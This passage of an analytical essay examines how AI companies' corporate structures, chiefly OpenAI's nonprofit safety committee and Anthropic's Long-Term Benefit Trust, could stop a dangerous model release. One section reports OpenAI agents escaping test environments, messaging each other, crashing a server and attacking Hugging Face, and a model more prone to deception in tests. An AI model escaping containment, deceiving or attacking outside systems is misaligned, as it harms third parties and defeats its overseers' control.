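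| Release it after studying the virus result | Lawful | Lawful unless no sensible person would approve |
| Release it without having set up any way to hear about such results | Possible personal liability | Possible personal liability |
| Release it knowing that this breaks a law | Bad faith | Bad faith |

The law protects directors who use their own judgment, even when that judgment is poor, so a chief executive who says company law forces a launch is almost always wrong. Critics have proposed several ways to give a public purpose more weight.

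### A purpose specific enough to breach

Variant and Marquis both want public benefit corporations to adopt purposes specific enough that a company could fail to meet them. Many current purposes are too vague. Veeva, a software company, promises to make the industries it serves "more productive", and the egg producer Vital Farms lists "bringing joy to our customers" as one of its public benefits. Variant suggests that an AI company could promise to release frontier models only after a named safety evaluation, or to keep a defined class of abilities out of its products.

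This would change the $2 billion vote only if the promise were a flat prohibition. If the promise were only the company's stated public benefit, section 365 would let the directors weigh it against profit and release the model anyway. But suppose the certificate banned the release of any model that helped novices make a dangerous virus in more than 1% of test runs. If the model gave such help in five of 400 runs (1.25%), the directors would have no authority to release it, and a shareholder could ask a court to stop them without having to argue that they had balanced safety and profit wrongly.

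It is hard to choose a rule that will stay sensible. With only five cases in 400 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 2.9%, so the outcome would depend heavily on luck and on how many runs the company chose to do. A test that is demanding this year may be useless next year, and changing the certificate takes a shareholder vote. A more general rule lasts longer but leaves more to the directors' judgment. OpenAI's certificate bars its directors from considering profit when they decide safety matters. This is part of a structure that Delaware's attorney general said "requires primacy for safety and security" (quoted in Delaware News, 2025).

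### Letting more people sue

Marquis objects that people harmed by AI have no practical recourse under the PBC statute. Delaware could let some of them, or a public official, sue. Someone with no stake in the $2 billion could then ask a judge to halt the release before anyone was hurt. But the judge would still have to apply section 365's lenient test, and the directors would probably win. Patients who hoped for new drugs might also sue to get the model released, since the company's conduct affects them too.

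An attorney general would be a better plaintiff than the general public, because one official would not bring contradictory suits. There is a precedent in charity law. Variant notes that Pennsylvania's attorney general sued in 2002 to stop a trust from selling the chocolate company Hershey, which it controlled. The attorney general could intervene because the trust was a charity. A PBC isn't one, so a legislature would have to create the power. It would also need to replace the lenient test, or the power would make little difference to the vote.

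### A "social business judgment standard"

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed in Fortune in May 2026 that courts examine how a company makes its safety decisions. He does not expect Congress to keep up with AI and thinks the companies are already writing the rules. Under his "social business judgment standard", a company would set its safety policies openly, with expert input and written reasons. It would make senior officers responsible for acting when a model crosses a danger threshold, audit itself, and report to an independent board committee.

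The standard would cover dangerous conduct that is legal, which the duty to monitor largely misses. The imagined board would fail the standard if it had rushed its model out over a weekend to match a rival, with no policy on viruses and nobody responsible for one. The directors would do much better if they followed a written policy, waited for the safety team's report and explained why they disagreed with it, even if they then released the model. A company could also set a lenient limit and follow it. Gadinis's proposal would make a careless release harder to defend, but it would do little about a deliberate one. The article also leaves open who could sue and what a court could order.

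### Profit caps, legal forms and vetoes

Weiss doubts that unusual company structures do much for safety. One of them is the profit cap, which OpenAI used for several years to limit what investors and staff could earn. In Weiss's example, a start-up worth $100 million has two equal owners, and a new safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. An owner without a cap gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. An owner with a cap of $50 million gains nothing if the feature succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails. That owner loses $2.5 million on average and so has a financial reason to oppose it.

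The $2 billion vote differs from that example because the gamble is releasing the model, not adopting a safety measure. An investor who had already reached the cap would gain nothing from the $2 billion and could lose everything if the model destroyed the company, so the cap would give that investor a reason to oppose release. Weiss's better objection is that many investors want something other than profit. In 2023, deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology. A cloud-computing company that wanted the model for its own customers would press for release with or without a cap.

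Weiss is also right that the PBC form adds little for directors who can connect safety to the company's long-term value, although it lets directors who cannot make that connection say so honestly. He thinks a contract can do more. Section 122(18), a recent addition to Delaware's corporation law, lets a company agree not to take specified actions without a particular shareholder's consent. If the imagined company had given a shareholder who cared about safety a veto over releases, the directors could not release the model without that shareholder's consent, whatever the company's legal form.

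Other shareholders might challenge such a contract as a breach of the directors' duties, and Weiss notes that courts have not yet settled how far the new section goes. A holder of the veto might also give way if the company depended on impatient investors for money and computing power. The holder could also lose the position altogether. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave an independent board power to defend the brand's social mission, but the agreement did not protect the board members' seats. Variant recounts that the arrangement lasted until late 2025, when Unilever spun the business off into a new company, Magnum, which decided that the independent directors no longer qualified and removed them.

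## OpenAI: a nonprofit board with power to stop a release

OpenAI has given a committee of its nonprofit parent power over the release of AI models, similar to the power Ben & Jerry's independent directors had until the brand's owner removed them. The idea goes back to the Charter that OpenAI published in April 2018.

In the Charter, OpenAI declared a primary fiduciary duty to humanity. It feared that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence would become a race with no time for precautions. If a careful project that shared its values came close to succeeding first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by lawyers, former OpenAI employees and others, quoted this promise in an open letter against the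 company's later restructuring.

The promise goes further than a safety framework because OpenAI would have to stop competing, not just delay a product. But it applies only if the other project is careful. If the imagined board's rival never ran the virus test, the promise would not oblige the board to stop. OpenAI also decides whether a rival is careful enough, and a company that trusts its own safety work above everyone else's may never decide that one is.

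As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors, far less than it thought it needed for computing power. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take money from investors. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest backers, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Directors who held a stake could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

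Under those rules, directors facing the $2 billion vote could have withheld the model without worrying about a shareholder suit. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to fire the CEO, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after most employees threatened to leave.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board had six members and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. No investor had a seat on it. On Friday 17 November, four directors dismissed Altman: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The board announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as board chair, and he resigned the same day.

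Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the directors to take Altman back. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many signers also had money at stake, because a planned share sale would have let them cash out at a valuation of $86 billion. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

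In their letter, the employees complained that the directors had said destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". The directors had a point, since their duty was to the mission and not to the company's survival, but they had no plan for pursuing the mission if the employees left.

Stavros Gadinis, the law professor who proposed the social business judgment standard, wrote in Fortune that "the capital won", but that is only part of the explanation. Microsoft's offer was a serious threat because nearly all the staff were willing to accept it. Staff would be unlikely to walk out if a board delayed a release by six weeks, but they might if it permanently withheld the company's best model.

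There is little evidence that the dismissal was an attempt to stop dangerous AI, though people often describe it that way. The board's announcement identified no dangerous model, and Shear wrote that the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. OpenAI later hired a law firm to review the events. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concern about product safety or the pace of development.

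Testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI supports the stated reason. Mira Murati, chief technology officer in 2023, said that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that a director who had voted to dismiss him, a former safety employee and an expert on nonprofits each suggested to the jury that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission.

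The directors' complaint was indirectly about safety. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee, testified about one such process, in which an internal body reviewed models before release. She conceded that the model she was discussing posed no huge risk, but she wanted processes "we know are being followed reliably", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

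The directors said they could not trust what the chief executive told them, and at least one of them included safety in that complaint. None of this testimony supports the inference that they were trying to hold back a particular system. Their complaint still matters for any duty to hold back, because a board depends on managers to report test results.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, it agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep the power to appoint the PBC's directors. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) argued in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that this was not enough, because Delaware law lets a PBC's directors put profit ahead of purpose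 no matter who appointed them. They wanted the PBC's certificate of incorporation to give the mission priority. OpenAI accepted this in October 2025, but only for safety and security issues.

Clause 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This replaces the balancing that the PBC statute would otherwise require. In the $2 billion vote, a director could not count the shareholders' $2 billion as a reason to release the model.

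But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that the release serves that mission because patients need the model, or because OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of careless rivals. Clause 8 therefore excludes the shareholders' interest in profit but not the main arguments for continuing to compete.

Under Clause 9, the Safety and Security Committee stays within the nonprofit and is to have "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the two documents that contain the details, a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC and a board resolution from September 2024. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval or what happens if the PBC disagrees.

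Clause 10 requires the committee's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the PBC's. The chair may attend all the PBC's board meetings and receives all the safety information its directors receive. This partly addresses the 2023 complaint. The chair no longer depends on the chief executive for a summary, but managers still decide what reaches the PBC's board.

Clause 11 lets the committee require precautions, including a halt to a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". If OpenAI's safety framework allowed the virus model because its help to novices fell just short of the limit, the committee could still stop the release. But the clause doesn't require it to do so at any particular level of danger.

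Clause 5 might create an obligation, because it gives the nonprofit's directors fiduciary duties to the mission and to the nonprofit's "public beneficiaries". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that an attorney general could in principle intervene if the committee failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons. This is the closest that the Charter's fiduciary duty to humanity has come to being enforceable. An attorney general would still have to prove why the committee acted as it did, so the campaigners want officials to insist on written reasons whenever an important decision is made.

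The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority (clause 11). It must also give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a material cut in its own special rights (clause 19). The notice gives the state time to object, but not a veto. Disputes under the memorandum go to the state court in San Francisco (clause 24). Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties, so a member of the public who fears a release cannot sue under it.

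Delaware obtained nearly the same conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the rule that only the mission may be considered in safety matters, the separate chair and the power to halt a release. California's agreement also commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state. More importantly, the two attorneys general represent different people. California's signed on behalf of the people of California, while Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to her department. She would therefore represent a person in Kenya endangered by a release, although only Delaware's voters can elect her.

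### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, every director of the nonprofit also sat on the PBC's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. If the PBC's directors wanted to release a model, the nonprofit board that could overrule them would consist of the same people plus Kolter.

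Directors who sit on both boards have different duties on each, and the memorandum requires annual training on the difference, which the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps to provide. According to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, former employee Todor Markov thought the overlap was somewhat less worrying because attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to the mission. But directors who have approved a launch on one board are unlikely to be its toughest critics on the other.

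Both attorneys general required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who does not sit on both boards. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Each joined both boards, so neither met the requirement. OpenAI also features their companies as customers on its website.

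OpenAI met the condition in September, about seven weeks before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He attends the PBC's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US government's AI testing body, but will take no part in evaluating models there.

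Christiano is an unusually worried director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His appointment is good evidence that OpenAI did not want a committee of loyalists, but he may not be able to stop a release. According to The Decoder, the committee in 2024 consisted of Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. If those four are still on it, three of its five members, counting Christiano, also sit on the PBC's board.

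### Whether the committee has ever stopped a release

For its first year and a half, the committee's record was secret. In a Fortune interview (2025), Kolter confirmed that it could request delays until OpenAI took certain precautions, but declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release.

He had to answer at Musk's trial in May 2026, and Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes his testimony that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He recalled no pushback from the company.

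So the committee has delayed at least two releases. Kolter did not say which models, and there is no public record of the committee permanently blocking a release. The lack of pushback is encouraging, but it also means the committee has not yet had to overrule managers who were determined to launch.

A harder case arose that summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In May, agents had found ways out of their test environments and started leaving each other messages. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and three days later OpenAI resumed its tests of hacking ability. About 700 agents then took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

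OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. If nobody did, the failure resembles the one at Blue Bell; otherwise, the committee let the tests continue. Halting a release would not have helped in either case, but the committee could have asked for stricter controls because clause 9 extends its oversight to model development. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of these failures.

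OpenAI slowed down after the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that it had also paused some internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, because it could not rule out that Astra had a "critical" ability to hack well-defended systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the company had volunteered its plans to delay the release.

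By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did have this ability but that its safeguards were now sufficient, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company released the model two days later. All three posts present the slowdown as OpenAI's own decision, guided by its Preparedness Framework, and do not mention the committee.

Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. It therefore presumably approved this one. The campaigners point out that the framework contained no safeguards for models at the critical level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. The committee had no written standard to apply and had to rely on its own judgment, so its reasons would be worth reading. Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's incidents by 11 September.

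Later that month OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more prone to deception in tests than earlier models. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the cancellation, but whether the committee played any part in the decision is not public. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives the company credit for the cancellation but argues that no private company should make such a decision.

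At least one delay has come from outside the company. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 in June while US officials reviewed its security risks, Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

The nonprofit's power matters most when managers want to launch a model and the committee does not. The two delays that Kolter described are the only known cases that come close to this, though a committee may have little to do if managers hold dangerous models back themselves.

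The committee may also lack the staff it needs to disagree with the company. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", though the nonprofit has the power to overrule the PBC on safety. In the virus case, a committee without its own experts would have to rely on the company's staff to tell it whether the result was a fluke.

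### Musk v. OpenAI

The public learned of the two delays only because Musk sued. Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, alleged that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable mission to enrich themselves. He testified that he had never objected to a for-profit arm, only to their "stealing the charity", according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). He asked for tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of the 2025 restructuring and the removal of both men, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI replied that he was trying to damage a competitor of his company xAI.

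On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued after the deadline set by the statute of limitations. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said she would have dismissed the case herself. Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict therefore leaves open whether the founders' early statements bound OpenAI to operate as a charity and whether the restructuring served the mission. The trial was also not about whether OpenAI's models were safe; the judge told the lawyers at the start that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

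Musk's delay does not prevent the attorneys general from enforcing the conditions they obtained in October 2025. Any breach would be recent, and California's attorney general is a party to the memorandum. But officials who chose not to oppose the restructuring may be reluctant to enforce its conditions in court. Obsolete points out that they had the power to challenge the restructuring and that OpenAI's threats to leave California made their choice partly political.

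### A mixed verdict

The Not For Private Gain campaigners, who had tried to stop the restructuring, concluded in November 2025 that it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original plan. Their comparison of the three structures explains why:

| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
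| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | The choice of directors, and approval on safety and security |
| Are investors' profits capped? | Yes | No commitment | No |
| Would the nonprofit govern artificial general intelligence? | Yes | No | No |

The 2019 structure looks strongest in this table, but the board failed to remove Altman under it. The committee's power is narrower than the old board's and may be easier to use, since delaying a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. The committee can also cite conditions that two states have endorsed, which the old board could not.

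The campaigners were less satisfied by September 2026. They rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases but "potentially noncompliant" on the rule that only the mission counts, citing the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Those incidents are better evidence of carelessness than of a breach of clause 8, because directors can make bad safety decisions without thinking about profit. The campaigners have a stronger case when they ask OpenAI to publish the committee's contract and disclose when and how it has used its powers. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot verify most of what his own committee does.

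They also worry about the nonprofit's financial interest. Besides its 26% stake, the nonprofit received the right to more shares if the PBC's shares grow at least tenfold in value within 15 years. That gives it a reason to favour speed, although clause 8 forbids the committee to consider this interest.

A public share sale, which OpenAI is considering for 2027, would put more pressure on the arrangement. Shareholders can already remove up to a third of the PBC's board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. If new share sales reduced the nonprofit's stake to 15%, about 78% would be enough, though the nonprofit would still choose the replacements.

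## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors, and its public shareholders

Anthropic has already sold shares to the public, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. The company protects its public purpose through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that chooses most of the directors and then has to rely on them. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release.

### The trust as designed in 2023

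Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, described it in 2023 in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They wrote that Anthropic's founders thought no outside laws or norms yet constrained AI companies the way they constrain other powerful technologies. The founders also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led commercially. They therefore wanted a body that would balance profit against the mission, which is a weaker aim than putting the mission first.

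The trust has places for five trustees. It holds a special class of share, Class T, which at first let the trustees elect one of the company's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trustees themselves own no shares in the company, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined them, so they gain nothing from a profitable launch.

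Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim, in this case the company's mission. Unlike an ordinary trust, it has no beneficiaries who can sue a trustee for neglecting them. The agreement instead gives the right to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. People whom a dangerous model might hurt cannot sue to enforce it, as is also true under the PBC statute.

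Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors. Trustees serve one-year terms and must consult the directors and chief executive about new appointments. They can ask the company for any information they reasonably need. The company may refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid an expense far greater than the benefit to the trust.

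The designers also provided ways to undo the trust. The trustees and shareholders could amend it together, as could the trustees and directors until the trust could elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of shareholders could also change it without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority was to grow over time. Morley and colleagues call this a "failsafe" but do not give the percentage. In October 2026, the LessWrong author loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement was still unpublished. The company's certificate of incorporation contained no way to override the trustees, so loops inferred that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement.

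### Who elects the seven directors

The board now has seven seats, and the power to fill them depends on which class of share someone holds.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
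| T | The trust (one share) | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only "certain limited matters" | No |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the directors. The Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) appears to give a different count, in which the trust elects three directors by itself and the general vote elects another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

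Both accounts are right, and the word "generally" explains the difference. The trust can fill three seats as it likes, and a fourth only with a candidate the committee accepts. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, read the final prospectus and likewise counted four seats for the trust, one of which needs an extra approval.

Ortutay expects the founders to control that committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, already sits on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors in that role but exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of the board, so a founder can legally help decide whom the trust may appoint.

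If the trustees and the committee cannot agree on a candidate, the seventh seat stays empty and the other six directors can tie three to three. loops notes that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing. If Anthropic kept that rule, an empty seat would favour management. The trust had a vacancy on the board as recently as early October.

The founders' share elects the three directors that the trust can't elect. Lichtenberg explains that if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. Public investors would then decide the matter. Otherwise they have almost no say, and the company warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

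### When management wants to release and the trustees object

Suppose the imagined company has Anthropic's structure, and its managers want to launch the virus model on Monday despite the test result. The trustees think the company should wait.

The trust is entitled to advance notice of some major actions, and loops gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model. Selling access to a model that stays on the company's own servers may not count as a transfer, so the trust might have no right to advance notice of it. The trustees could demand the test results, but only if they knew there was something to ask about.

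The trustees cannot forbid a launch. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) says that the trust can delay or stop a release. That is true of OpenAI's safety committee, but it contradicts Anthropic's filing. It is also hard to reconcile with the article's own quotation from Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who said the trustees have no authority over daily decisions.

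It is unclear whether managers must ask the board about such a release. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). In practice, managers start by applying the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The board can still overrule managers, but with all seven seats filled that takes four votes, so the trust's three unrestricted appointees would need one more director to join them. They would probably hear about the virus result, because the board's safety and risk committee consists of two directors whom the trust elected, the drug company chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. But directors don't take orders from whoever elected them, and the trust's appointees might side with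 management after studying the evidence.

The trustees could then replace them. Delaware law normally lets the only holder of a class of shares vote in writing, without a meeting, so a removal might take a day unless the charter says otherwise. Finding a successor takes much longer. The director Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and five months later the trust had not filled the seat.

| What the trustees could do | Likely time (estimated) | Who could block it |
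|---|---|---|
| Advise managers and directors to wait | Hours | Nobody, but nobody has to agree |
| Demand the test results | Days | Management, on limited grounds |
| Persuade the board to order a delay | Days | Any four directors |
| Replace three directors | A day to remove them, perhaps months to replace them | People with enough votes to overrule the trust |
| Replace the fourth | The same, plus the time to obtain consent | The nominating committee |

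Only the first three steps could happen before Monday, and they work only if the directors already share the trustees' concern. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority". Three new directors could still lose a vote four to three.

The trust has more influence over a decision that takes months, such as whether to withhold the model permanently. It could choose directors who take the danger seriously, and managers who expect to answer to those directors have a reason to avoid conflict with them. But a longer dispute also gives the trust's opponents time to overrule it.

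### Who can overrule the trustees now

Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is presumably why employees hold Class E shares, which Popular AI describes as carrying votes on specified protections. Stokel-Walker says that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

In the virus case, the founders can therefore probably keep an unwelcome candidate out of the seventh seat. If the trustees pressed on anyway, the founders could ask the staff to help them change the trust. The staff might not agree. Many people joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and a public campaign to take away the trustees' power might drive some of them out. At OpenAI in 2023 the employees sided with the chief executive, but the directors had given them little explanation. Trustees who could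 point to an alarming virus test could make a better case to Anthropic's staff.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anyone who bought the shares can hardly complain that they didn't know about the mission. The prospectus cover sets out the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation and describes the governance structure as "novel". According to Lichtenberg, the risk warnings mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

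Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found less commitment in it than these passages suggest. He thinks Anthropic downplays both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, many shareholders would be surprised if the board later withheld a very profitable model, even though it would be within its rights.

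At the market debut, Dario Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

### The money that depends on growth

Investors paid a record $81.3 billion in the public offering, at $83 a share, and seven companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Including the extra shares the banks had an option to buy, the total came to nearly $120 billion. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed the second day of trading at $88.91, about 7% above the offer price.

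Most of this money will go to computing power. According to Zinner, Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company kept about $117 billion from the share sales, which could cover that year's payments and leave $46 billion, so it can afford to hold a model back for six weeks.

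Withholding its best models permanently would be harder for Anthropic. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. At that rate, it would take more than 13 years to cover $900 billion, even with no other expenses. The company has committed to spending that makes sense only if sales keep growing fast, and sales depend on having models that customers prefer to a rival's.

Some of Anthropic's financing depends more directly on growth. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom supplies Anthropic's computing equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent, and has bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock. Suppliers like these get no general vote with their new shares, which are Class N. Their contracts still give them influence, though Zinner cautions that there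 is no evidence a supplier has used its contractual rights to pressure Anthropic.

The people who could overrule the trustees also own stock. Each co-founder holds about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the offer price. A delay that knocked 5% off the share price would cost each of them $1 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each would still personally lose about $200 million. The company's charitable fund, which holds 846.8 million shares worth about $70 billion, also benefits from a high share price, so directors could tell themselves that a profitable launch helps good causes.

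The listing has also strained Anthropic's relations with people who might have backed the trustees in a dispute. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

### Guardians who do too little or too much

A mission guardian is a person or body in a company's structure with the power to put the company's public purpose before investors' wishes. OpenAI's nonprofit directors and Anthropic's trustees are examples. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter argue that such guardians are more dangerous than they look. Both companies raise billions of dollars from people who want a profit, but let self-appointed outsiders decide how much of that profit to give up.

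Critics usually argue that guardians will do too little, because nobody rewards them for defending the mission and they face constant pressure from founders, investors and employees paid in shares. Fried and Reiter accept this but think guardians may also do too much. Guardians don't answer to investors and bear none of the losses they cause, so they may act rashly. This can hurt investors and also defeat the guardians' own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

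Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they considered selling ice cream there inconsistent with the mission. Counterboycotts followed, several American states sold their investments, and the directors and Unilever fought each other in court. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and its market value fell by billions, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth.

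The directors also lost on the issue itself. In 2022 Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. The sales had previously depended on a contract that would expire, but after Unilever's decision the directors could do nothing to end them.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. On their reading, the board dismissed Altman "apparently in part for safety-related reasons", nearly wiped out the investors and had to reverse course. Safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors, and OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. They think its 2025 restructuring does little to prevent a repeat, because the nonprofit can still override investors.

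OpenAI is the weaker of the two examples, because the board probably didn't dismiss Altman to stop a dangerous system, and the investors never suffered the losses. Fried and Reiter's claim about the mission is better supported, since most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats and he got his job back.

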